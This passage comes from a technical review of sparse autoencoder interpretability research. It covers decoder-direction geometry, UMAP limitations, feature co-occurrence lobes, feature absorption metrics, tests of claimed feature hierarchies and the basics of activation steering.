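*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in October 2024) made both the easy comparison and a stricter one for Gemma 2 2B. It rejected the hypothesis that the decoder directions come from an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. Ranked from largest to smallest, the variances fell roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

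For the stricter comparison, they estimated how much lower the cloud's entropy is than that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. A larger gap means more clustering. The result is hard to use because they conclude that the middle layers are strongly clustered but report a smaller gap there. Their printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy also lacks a factor of one half before the sum of log variances.

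### Why two directions may be close

Even a cosine far above the stricter baseline has several possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same pair.

| Possible reason | A way to check |
|---|---|
| The concepts are related | Raters who can't see the cosines judge the labels of close pairs more alike than those of other pairs |
| One broad feature has split | A narrower SAE has a single feature that covers both |
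| The features tile one curved set | Their activations peak at neighbouring values, such as Tuesday and Wednesday |
| The concepts often occur together in the training text | Counts from the raw text predict the cosine |
| Many directions share a component | The cosine falls when that component is removed |
| Training produced a duplicate | Both are active on the same tokens, or one is dead |

A dictionary can contain duplicate features because a penalty on total activation does little to prevent them. Two identical features with activations of 1.5 each incur the same penalty as one with an activation of 3. An L0 that is too low can also raise the cosine similarities between feature directions across a whole dictionary.

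The near-identical pairs that Michaud and colleagues found in one Gemma Scope SAE show how hard it can be to choose among these explanations. One feature in each pair is dead, and many of the live ones respond to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the features may have begun to tile a curved set, and that one of each pair died as the two moved too close together, but they have no direct evidence for this.

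### What a UMAP map keeps

UMAP is a popular method for drawing high-dimensional points on a page. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then moves dots around the page so that linked dots end up close together and others are pushed apart. *UMAP* (2018) explains that the method treats local distances as more important than long ones and may be a poor choice for someone interested mainly in global structure.

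Some distortion is unavoidable, because thirty-six perpendicular directions are all equally far apart, but no more than three dots on a page can be. A reader can therefore put some trust in which dots are neighbours, but much less in the gaps between clusters. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the sizes of clusters can mislead too. In an example from *ClusterGraph* (2024), a UMAP plot shows one cluster as an outlier at the edge and another near the middle, yet in the original space the outlier is closer to the central cluster than the other one is.

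The layout also depends on where the dots start. According to *SQuadMDS* (2022), two runs that start from different random positions will very probably differ in their global arrangement. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) compared such runs and found that layouts made with UMAP's default attraction between points did not resemble one another.

*Llama Scope* contains a typical map. He, Shu and colleagues started with one feature that activates on historical events harmful to humanity, then collected the features with the highest cosine similarity to it: six from a ReLU SAE, six from a TopK SAE of the same width, and 24 from a TopK SAE four times as wide. GPT-4o described each feature from its strongest activations, and all 36 fitted a theme of threats to humanity. On the map, features for large wars are in one corner, and features for climate change, pandemics and financial crises are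 in other areas.

The descriptions are enough to establish the shared theme. The subgroups depend more on the map, which UMAP made from only 36 points. UMAP's designers warn of poor results with fewer than 500.

He, Shu and colleagues caution that cosine similarity does not directly measure semantic similarity, though they found that features with high cosines tended to have similar interpretations. The lowest cosine between any two of the 36 features is 0.28, about three times the largest value in their random simulation. The way they chose the group partly explains this. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.53 with the starting feature, and are otherwise unrelated, would have a cosine of about 0.28 with each other. The three SAEs were also trained on the same activations, so some of the dots may be copies of the same feature.

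The map also shows how hard it is to tell a feature for a related concept from a split feature. The wider SAE has a feature for Brexit, and the closest feature in the smaller SAEs responds to historical movements in general. He, Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that wider SAEs learn entirely new features, but splitting the general feature into narrower ones could produce the same result.

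### Parallelograms

A more ambitious geometric claim is that the difference between two directions has a meaning. In the classic example from word vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for such shapes by computing the differences between pairs of SAE decoder directions and clustering them. If one direction turned countries into their capitals, the difference between Austria and Vienna should fall in the same cluster as the difference between Switzerland and Bern.

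Their search of SAE features found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations, and found that even these were far from forming parallelograms. The differences between paired words' activations varied most with word length, which has nothing to do with the relation.

To remove such distractions, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which pairs with the same relation agree and pairs with different relations differ. The parallelograms became much clearer. But LDA uses the relation labels, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it can group a modest number of pairs under almost any labels. The improvement would be more convincing if it held for word pairs left out of the LDA fit, or if it were larger than the improvement from shuffled relation labels, but Li and colleagues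 describe neither check. Their evidence for parallelograms also comes from activations, and their search among the SAE features themselves had an essentially negative result.

### Lobes of features that are active together

Li and colleagues have better evidence for coarser structure. They asked whether features that tend to be active in the same passages also have similar decoder directions. They ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features were active within the same block of 256 tokens.

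They tried five ways of turning these counts into a similarity score. The phi coefficient, which is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, worked best:

$$\phi=\frac{N\,n_{ij}-n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\;n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

Here N is the number of blocks, nᵢ and nⱼ count the blocks in which each feature is active, and nᵢⱼ counts those in which both are. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they should overlap in about 10 blocks, which gives φ = 0. An overlap of 50 gives φ = 0.44. A cruder score, the share of blocks in which the features agree, would be high in both cases (0.82 and 0.90) because the features agree mostly in blocks where neither is active.

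Clustering the features by phi gave groups that Li and colleagues call lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one is active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe splits roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

The clustering used no information about directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether the clusters were related to direction. They clustered the features again by decoder cosine and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the cosine-based labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier trained on random directions.

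These tests leave little doubt that the association exists, but they don't measure its strength. With 16,000 features, even a weak association would be many standard deviations from chance. How often a feature activates could also influence both its direction and its co-occurrence with others, so a stricter test would shuffle labels only among features that activate about equally often.

### Geometry from the training text

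Li and colleagues don't explain why features that are active together should point in similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation that needs nothing except word counts. They trained small autoencoders on passages from Wikipedia, recording only which of 10,000 common words each passage contains. Unlike SAEs, these autoencoders compress the list of words into fewer dimensions, so they have to store the words in superposition. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its direction, the reconstruction is

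$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

The sum is interference from other words. Interference between two words can help if they often occur together. In the standard account of superposition, however, interference is noise, and the best arrangement keeps directions as close to perpendicular as possible.

In an invented example, the squared length of the "Christmas" direction is 0.5, its dot products with "December" and "carol" are both 0.4, and the bias is −0.3. A passage with all three words gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.0, which is the correct value. A passage with "December" alone gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, close to the correct value of 0. The trade-off is that the autoencoder reconstructs "Christmas" poorly when it appears alone, at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, but such passages are rare. Prieto and colleagues found a real case of this trade-off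 in "Beatles", which their model reconstructs badly in isolation but much better among related words.

With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names on a UMAP plot. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is commonly used to train language models. This fits the theory, because arrangements that exploit co-occurrence can work with much smaller weights.

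The months of the year formed a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The same circle appeared when Prieto and colleagues analysed the word counts directly, without an autoencoder. These autoencoders receive no information about word order and do not predict text. Clusters and circles in a language model's features could therefore reflect only which words appear in the same passages, with no further significance for how the model computes. Co-occurrence is enough to produce such shapes, but the experiment can't show that it produces the ones found in language models.

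Prieto and colleagues also give counterexamples. They trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, and showed it each pair of cities only once so that the inputs had no useful correlations. The network's representations still contained a map of the United States. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two directions that encode a city's coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those two. This showed that the network computes with the coordinates in its map. The same was not shown for the months, although a plot of them could look just as tidy.

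### One curved set, many features

Several features may jointly describe a concept that lies on a curve, but the angles between them are a poor guide to which ones belong together. For example, four features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct a circle, and their cosines with one another are 0 or −1. Clustering by high cosine would therefore put each in its own group.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an April 2026 preprint by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent such a set. In capture, a few features span the space that contains the curve, and all of them are active at every point on it. In shattering, each feature is active only on its own stretch of the curve. Dilution lies in between, with many redundant features in overlapping groups.

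They compared five measures of whether two features belong together, using three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperatures) in Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they picked an SAE's three most relevant features. They drew a 9 × 9 matrix for each measure. If the measure is good, its matrix should show three distinct blocks, one for each concept.

| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
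| Decoder cosine | The angle between two directions | No clear blocks |
| Pearson correlation | Whether two activations rise and fall together | No clear blocks |
| Pointwise mutual information | How much more often both are active than if they were independent, as a logarithm | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one is active, given that the other is | Clear blocks |
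| Ising coupling | The link that remains between two features after accounting for all the others | Clear blocks |

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. It assigns each feature a value sᵢ of 1 if active and −1 if not, and fits the probability of every combination as

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when features i and j are independent given all the others. Features for "flour" and "oven" might be active together only because both words occur in recipes. If the dictionary also has a recipe feature, their coupling can be close to zero even though they are correlated.

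Features that capture a curve together have positive couplings, while features that capture it one at a time have strongly negative ones, so a search for groups should count strong couplings of either sign. Conditional co-activation would miss a perfectly shattered set, in which no two features are ever active together. The method's success here fits the other main finding of Bhalla and colleagues, that real SAEs mostly dilute, meaning that reconstructing a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies.

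The comparison covers only nine features in one layer of one model, and readers have to judge the blocks by eye. Each group also consists of features picked for their response to one kind of prompt, which may favour measures of joint activity over measures of angle. The theoretical argument against relying on cosine similarity is stronger than the evidence from this experiment.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by their Ising couplings, without using labels. They recovered known sets for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unfamiliar one that seems to track measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because features with mixed roles blur the couplings. On synthetic data with known curves, the blocks of coupled features were clean when 8 to 16 features were active and weaker with fewer or more.

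Their results are probably compatible with the lobes, where features that were active together also tended to have similar directions, because the two analyses used different scales. Li and colleagues divided a whole dictionary into two or three groups and counted joint activity within blocks of 256 tokens. Features for Monday and Thursday could therefore belong to the same lobe if they are often active in the same passage, even if they are rarely active on the same token.

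Researchers can also use decoder directions to help find curved sets by looking for shared planes instead of small angles. All the features on a circle lie in one plane, even those at right angles to each other. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups directions that together span a low-dimensional space. Such a group is evidence of a curved set only if it contains more features than dimensions, since any three directions fit into a three-dimensional space.

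### What each figure can support

| Figure | Claim it can support | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour histogram | The dictionary has more nearly parallel directions than expected | Random vectors with the same mean and covariance, and a count without dead features |
| Similarity matrix | Features in a group are more alike, by the chosen measure, than features from different groups | Groups fixed in advance, and the same matrix with shuffled group labels |
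| UMAP map | Certain features are close neighbours and worth inspecting | Cosines in the original space, and maps from several random starts |
| Co-activation graph | Features are active in the same contexts, or take turns | Shuffling among features of similar frequency, and counts over both tokens and passages |

The order of the rows in a similarity matrix determines what patterns a reader sees. If researchers cluster the features by cosine and then sort the matrix by cluster, even random directions will show faint blocks along the diagonal. Sorting by labels that people assigned without seeing the cosines avoids this problem. Even then, a clear block doesn't show that the model uses the features in similar ways, since directions that match closely by cosine can still fail a causal test.

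## How can a claimed hierarchy of features be tested?

The claim that features form a hierarchy is stronger than the claim that their decoder directions are close together, because two directions can be close without either feature being more general than the other. Papers usually illustrate a hierarchy with a tree diagram that has a label at every node. The diagram can look sensible even if its "mammal" feature never activates on sentences about pigs.

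### Splitting, nesting and taxonomy

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for three claims that need different tests:

- Splitting: as the dictionary widens, several narrower features replace one broad feature. A test has to compare SAEs of different widths.
- Nesting: the tokens that activate one feature lie inside the set of tokens that activate another. A test can count activity within a single SAE.
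- Taxonomy: the nesting agrees with a human classification. A test needs a classification that nobody derived from the SAE.

One claim can hold without the others. If a "starts with L" feature splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, the wider dictionary may no longer have a general feature that the two can nest in. A "pig" feature may nest inside a feature that is active on nearly every noun, but that nesting isn't evidence for a category of mammals.

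Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) look for feature splitting in *A is for Absorption* by letting a k-sparse probe for "starts with L" use one more feature at a time. They count a split if an extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is high only if both are.) In one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a second feature clearly helped for L, because one feature was active on lowercase l and the other on capital L. A second feature added little for N. A split found this way shows that several features share a concept, but it doesn't show that a narrower SAE had one feature for the whole concept.

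In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare SAEs of different widths. They take the feature for a letter in an SAE with about 4,000 features and look for its "fragments" in an SAE with 65,000. A feature counts as a fragment if at least half of the tokens it is active on also activate the original feature. In TopK SAEs with an L0 of 40, they found a median of 579 fragments, which covered 75% of the original feature's tokens. At an L0 of 640, they found 39,400, more than half of the larger SAE's features. The original feature is probably active on so many tokens at that L0 that almost any feature counts as a fragment of it.

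### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Nesting often fails because of feature absorption, in which a general feature does not fire on some of the cases it should cover and a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss.

Let the perpendicular unit vectors m and p be the directions for "mammal" and "pig". A token about a pig has the activation m + p, and a token about any other mammal has the activation m. The obvious dictionary has the decoder directions m and p, and needs two active features for a pig. Another dictionary has the decoder directions m and m + p. Its "pig" feature alone reconstructs the activation of a pig token exactly, so its "mammal" feature can stay at zero.

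Training can move gradually from one dictionary to the other. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with m − δp as the encoder direction for "mammal" and p + δm as the decoder direction for "pig". On a pig token, the "mammal" feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the "pig" feature an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,m + (p+\delta m) = m+p$$

The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, but the average sum of activations, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ, is

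$$P(\text{pig})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{other mammal})$$

If 5% of tokens are about pigs and 20% are about other mammals, full absorption lowers the average total activation per token from 0.30 to 0.25. This assumes that the "pig" direction can grow to a length of 1.41. If designers fix the length at 1, the "pig" activation has to be 1.41 instead, and the average still falls, but only to about 0.27.

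The proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't show that training must end in absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with four features on activations made from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific direction occurred only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the specific feature but still recovered the other two.

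They also found a milder form, partial absorption. When the strength of the general direction varied, its feature stayed weakly active on the shared cases, at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and switched off when the direction was weaker than usual. Absorption also occurred with imperfect nesting. When the specific direction occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation on shared cases was still only 0.67.

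Absorption also makes trees built from decoder directions misleading. In the pig example, the original "pig" direction is perpendicular to "mammal", but the absorbing "pig" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "mammal". A tree that links features by cosine similarity would connect "pig" to "mammal" because the "mammal" feature no longer responds to pigs.

### Counting absorption by ablation

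To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a general concept whose cases they can list exactly. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They give Gemma 2 2B a few examples that pair a word with its first letter, followed by a new word, and read the activation at that word.
2. For each letter, they train an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation, and use k-sparse probing to find the letter's main SAE features, including any splits.
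3. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
4. For each of these words, they estimate how far ablating each feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other 25.
5. They count the word as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

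The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S-words, the main features miss 150 of them, and 40 of those 150 pass the last step, the miss rate is 15% but the absorption rate is 4%.

The last step detects cases like one in Gemma, where a feature that looks like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, does not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from its contribution before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

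They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs on small Qwen and Llama models, and found more of it in sparser SAEs. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They consider the rate an underestimate because it ignores words for which several features together encode the letter or the main feature is weakly active. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating features at the word has little effect.

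### Counting absorption by projection

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation test with a measurement of the activation itself. Let d be a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction. If feature i has the activation fᵢ and the decoder direction wᵢ, its share of the letter's signal is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i\,(w_i\cdot d)}{x\cdot d}$$

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues apply the metric, they count a word as absorbed if none of the main features activate and some other feature has a share of at least 40% and meets the same minimum cosine of 0.025. Karvonen and colleagues also extended their version to partial absorption and to absorption by several features. The projection doesn't depend on later layers, so it works at any depth.

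For the same reason, the two metrics can disagree:

| What happens on a word | Ablation metric | Projection metric |
|---|---|---|
| One other feature carries the letter, and later layers use it | Counts it | Counts it |
| One other feature carries the letter, but later layers don't use it there | Doesn't count it | Counts it |
| Several features carry equal parts | Doesn't count it | Can count it |
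| The main feature is only weakly active | Doesn't count it | Can count it |

A blog post by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, reports a disagreement of this sort when it applies both metrics to a different property, whether a word begins with a capital. On Gemma 2 2B, a projection test for a single dominant feature gave an absorption rate of 12%, against 3% for random directions. The ablation metric found no absorption in any of 727 candidate words on the same model, or in any of 273 on the larger Gemma 2 9B. The larger model answers the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation metric did find absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither inability to do the task nor a broken metric explains the zero result.

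The result is only suggestive, because the 12% comes from 130 words and its confidence interval slightly overlaps that of the random directions. It also covers only one property, one family of models and one family of SAEs. kubadvorak suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several features. If so, a zero from the ablation metric wouldn't prove that nothing is wrong, because that metric doesn't count shared absorption. The safer conclusion is that a projection rate should come with the rate for random directions, and that neither metric has had much testing outside spelling.

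### Nested or merely broad?

The most direct test of nesting measures how often the general feature (the parent) is active when the specific one (the child) is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured this on the first-letter task in SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues' suite. The parent is the main feature for a letter, and a child is any other feature for which at least half of the tokens it activates on begin with that letter. The results below come from three separately trained TopK SAEs with 65,000 features.

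| L0 | Parent active, given that a child is | Letter's tokens on which only a child is active | Parent's precision for its letter | Letters with at least half their tokens activating the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 42% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 16% | 8.9 |

The percentages in the second column rise steadily with L0, but the parent features also become less specific to their letters. At an L0 of 640, the parent for a typical letter is active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. A feature that is active on almost everything will be active whenever a child is, so the 99% is close to meaningless as evidence of hierarchy. Even the improvement from 41% to 91% came with a fall in precision from 80% to 42%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that any claim about an SAE's structure should state its L0.

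A low rate can also mislead. Up to half of a child's tokens may fall outside the letter, so even a perfect detector for the letter could be inactive half the time the child is active.

The absorbing features show the same looseness. In one SAE with 4,000 features, the parent feature for S missed 682 test tokens, and one other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens begin with S. A true subtype of "starts with S" would respond only to tokens that begin with S, just as every pig is a mammal. These two features only overlap, and the SAE uses the more specific one where they do.

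Zhang, Lin and colleagues generalise from this that absorption is an overlap between features rather than a hierarchy. They count a feature as inside its parent if the parent is active on at least 70% of the feature's tokens, and none of 7,067 absorbing features met this threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary absorption stops the parent from activating on the child's tokens. A "pig" feature that had completely absorbed "mammal" would therefore also fail the test. Their better evidence is that about half of the absorbing features' tokens do not start with the parent's letter.

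Missed cases alone don't measure absorption. Across SAEs, the overall miss rate barely correlated with the absorption rate (r = 0.15), while the share of tokens that the parent misses when another feature associated with the letter is active correlated with it strongly (r = 0.95). Some misses happen because the language model itself represents the letter weakly. The parent missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" whose first letter the probe could still identify, but only one was absorbed. Some very sparse ReLU SAEs had low absorption rates only because they had no adequate feature for the letter.

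### Does the tree match a human taxonomy?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested whether SAEs preserve a hierarchy that people define in advance. They listed 1,614 nested pairs of concepts, most of them about spelling, such as "starts with st" inside "starts with s". Another pair is weekdays inside words for time. For each concept, they took the narrowest feature that is active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They then checked whether the two features for each pair nest as the concepts do. Over 36 SAEs, this gave 58,104 comparisons.

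Only 0.8% of the pairs kept their order. In 39%, both concepts had effectively the same feature, so the SAE didn't distinguish them. In 29%, neither feature lay inside the other. In most of the rest, the larger concept had no usable feature.

A pair of features could fail to nest just because the smaller concept is small. To check, Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced two-letter prefixes with random subsets of the same letter, matched for size. The share of pairs in which neither feature lay inside the other fell from 27% to 1.4%, so small size does not explain the failures. The features for letters mean roughly "this letter near the start". Words beginning with "tw" therefore fit the features for both t and w, and in one SAE the narrower of the two was w. A tree with "tw" under "w" correctly describes how those features behave, even though it would look like a mistake.

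Starting from the features gives a more favourable result. For each feature, they found the narrowest other feature that contains it. A language model wrote a rule for each feature in the pair, and they tested the rules on new tokens. A pair passed if the broader rule accepted the narrower feature's tokens and the narrower rule rejected the rest of the broader feature's tokens. When the broader feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of 40 pairs passed, including pairs that placed Reuters and CNN features under a news media feature. When it was active on more than 10%, 3% of 37 pairs passed. Unrelated features of the same size never passed.

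SAEs contain some sensible hierarchies, but 87% of nested features sit under a feature so broad that the nesting probably means little. A diagram of a few well-chosen branches would show the Reuters and CNN cases and leave out that 87%. The experiments used single words without ordinary context, so they can't show whether hierarchies of more abstract concepts are more meaningful.

### Separate scores for separate failures

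*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy and a way to measure each. The requirements concern single concepts, the structure of the tree and activity. The paper works with images, but the measures need only feature activations and a way to compare inputs.

| Level | Requirement | How they measure it |
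|---|---|---|
| Concept | Each feature is interpretable | Similarity among the images that activate it |
| Structure | A parent is more abstract than its child | The parent's images are less alike than the child's |
| Structure | Siblings are related | Similarity between the average images of a parent's children |
| Activity | A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
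| Activity | The parent is at least as strong | How often its activation is at least the child's, when both are active |
| Activity | Parents usually have a more specific form | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Activity | Parent and child strengthen together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The abstractness score doesn't distinguish an abstract parent from a feature that responds to an incoherent mixture of images, because the images are less alike in both cases. It needs to be reported alongside the interpretability score.

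The last requirement detects what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Suppose a "tennis racket" feature has activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four images, and its parent "tennis" has activations of 9.0, 8.7, 8.4 and 8.1. The parent is active and stronger than the child on every image, so it scores 100% on both of those tests. But the rank correlation is −1, because the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. The parent loses part of its signal to the child, as in the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced with synthetic data.

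Grandien and colleagues found that SAEs on visual data generally support sensible hierarchies, but that both hard and soft absorption systematically reduce their quality. Separate scores matter here because an average over all seven could hide a parent feature that has the right label and position but does not activate for half its children.

### When children collapse into the parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts when an SAE will represent a whole family of concepts with one shared direction and lose the specific features. The preprint also calls this absorption, but it is nearly the opposite of what the absorption metrics count. They count cases like the pig example, where the specific feature remains and the general one fails to fire. The preprint acknowledges the difference, but a reader who sees only the word "absorption" could easily mistake HiPACE's formula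 for a prediction of absorption rates.

The theory gives each child a direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent direction that the whole family shares, rᵢ is unique to the child, and α sets how distinctive the children are. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. When k children are present, an SAE can encode them in two ways:

- With one feature per child, the error is zero and the sparsity cost is λk, where λ is now the price of each active feature.
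- With one feature for the parent, the squared error is α²k and the sparsity cost is λ.

The parent is cheaper when λ is above the boundary

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.25 × 2 / 1 = 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the parent feature has a lower loss (0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1) than separate child features (1.2). At λ = 0.4, the separate features have the lower loss, 0.8 compared with 0.9. If only one child is present, both options use one feature, but the child feature reconstructs the activation exactly, so the parent never has the lower loss. The theory therefore applies only when several members of a family are present in the same activation.

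In simulations, the predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed transition in all 30 settings. This mostly checked the formula, since the simulation compared the same two options. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and their transition was within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAE kept a parent feature alongside features for what distinguishes the children, a mixture that the simple boundary doesn't account for.

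For a real model, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues combined public SAEs for Pythia-160M with noun families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each family, they measured how much better the decoder directions match the parent than the children. They then correlated this gap with a stand-in for the predicted boundary, controlling for family size. A higher boundary should mean less collapse and a smaller gap, so the correlation should be negative.

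They developed the measure on 50 families, then fixed it and tested it on families it had never seen:

| Layer | Correlation on development families | Correlation on held-out families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 | 41 |

They also shuffled the families 500 times, replacing each family's children with words from other families. None of the shuffled versions gave as strong a correlation as the real families, so family size and the mere grouping of words don't explain the result.

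These controls are better than those in most work on hierarchies. But Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had preregistered a different measure, which they abandoned after finding that family size dominated it. The replacement computes the family's direction differently in the two layers. With the layer 6 method, real families in layer 11 did no better than shuffled ones (p = 0.108). The shuffling also didn't jointly match words for frequency, lexical similarity or depth in WordNet. The results support a link between families of meaning and the layout of this SAE's dictionary in one small model, but they don't establish that a "fruit" feature is active whenever an "apple" feature is.

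### What to print beside a tree diagram

A tree diagram should give at least two numbers for every link: how often the parent is active when the child is, and how often the parent is active overall. Without them, all three links in the following invented example would look the same.

| Link | Parent active, given that the child is | Parent active on all tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
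| mammal → dog | 95% | 1% | Good evidence of nesting |
| mammal → pig | 5% | 1% | Absorption, or a wrong link |
| noun → dog | 95% | 94% | Hardly better than chance |

The next step in testing the link between "pig" and "mammal" is to look at the tokens on which the "pig" feature is active and the "mammal" feature is not. If an ordinary probe still detects "mammal" in those activations and the "pig" feature supplies that direction, absorption is probably why the "mammal" feature is inactive. Otherwise the link may be wrong.

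Most methods for building trees involve choices, such as the threshold for drawing a link or a layer picked because its results look good. Researchers should make these choices on one set of families and report scores on another, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues did. Testing only on new sentences about the same families wouldn't show that the method works for other categories.

The comparison tree should have the same shape as the original, but with children swapped between parents, preferably children that are active about equally often. This comparison is needed because some scores are high for almost any tree. For example, if a parent has 50 unrelated children, each independently active on 5% of tokens, at least one will be active on about 92% of tokens. A shuffled tree would get nearly the same score, which would show that the high score doesn't depend on the claimed hierarchy.

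Some SAE architectures are designed to learn a hierarchy of features. Grandien and colleagues discuss one that places lower-level expert SAEs beneath a high-level SAE, and Cao and colleagues' *Tree SAE* (2026) is another attempt. If an architecture allows a child to be active only when its parent is, the parent will be active 100% of the times the child is, even on data with no hierarchy. The evidence for a hierarchy then has to come from the labels. On new text, the parent should respond to the whole category, and each child to a recognisable part of it.

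## Does steering with a feature have the effect its label predicts?

A feature's label describes when the feature is active, so it may not predict what amplifying the feature does. A "French text" feature could detect French perfectly and still, when amplified, make a model write English sentences about Paris. Steering tests the effect by experiment, unlike most of the evidence on labels and geometry, but the results depend heavily on how strongly the experimenter amplifies the feature and what comparison they use.

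### Adding and clamping

The simplest form of steering is addition:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here wᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, α is the strength, and mᵢ is a scale factor, often the feature's highest activation on some corpus. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) uses this formula on Gemma 3 4B, with α = 2 to amplify each feature and α = −2 to suppress it.

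The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, run the SAE, overwrite the activation of feature i with c, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error term. Since the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the edit reduces to

$$x \leftarrow x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

In the first worked example, the activation was (2.0, 3.5, 1.6), and feature A had direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation of 3. Adding 10 units of A gives (8.0, 11.5, 1.6). Clamping A to 10 adds only 7 units and gives (6.2, 9.1, 1.6). On a token where A is inactive, both methods add 10 units. Clamping a feature to zero is called ablation. If the experimenter leaves out the error term, the edit also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output can change even when the clamp value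 c equals the feature's original activation.

Weak steering does nothing and very strong steering produces garbled text, so researchers usually try several strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 clamping values, from 100 to 575, and choose one for each feature, because there is no reason to expect the same value to work best for every feature.

The result can also depend on which tokens are steered, though both papers steer every token by default. Danilov and colleagues report that amplifying certain early-layer features makes the AI assistant drop a role-played persona and start commenting on how it would play the part. In longer conversations, this happened only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn, so steering only the model's own replies would have shown no effect.

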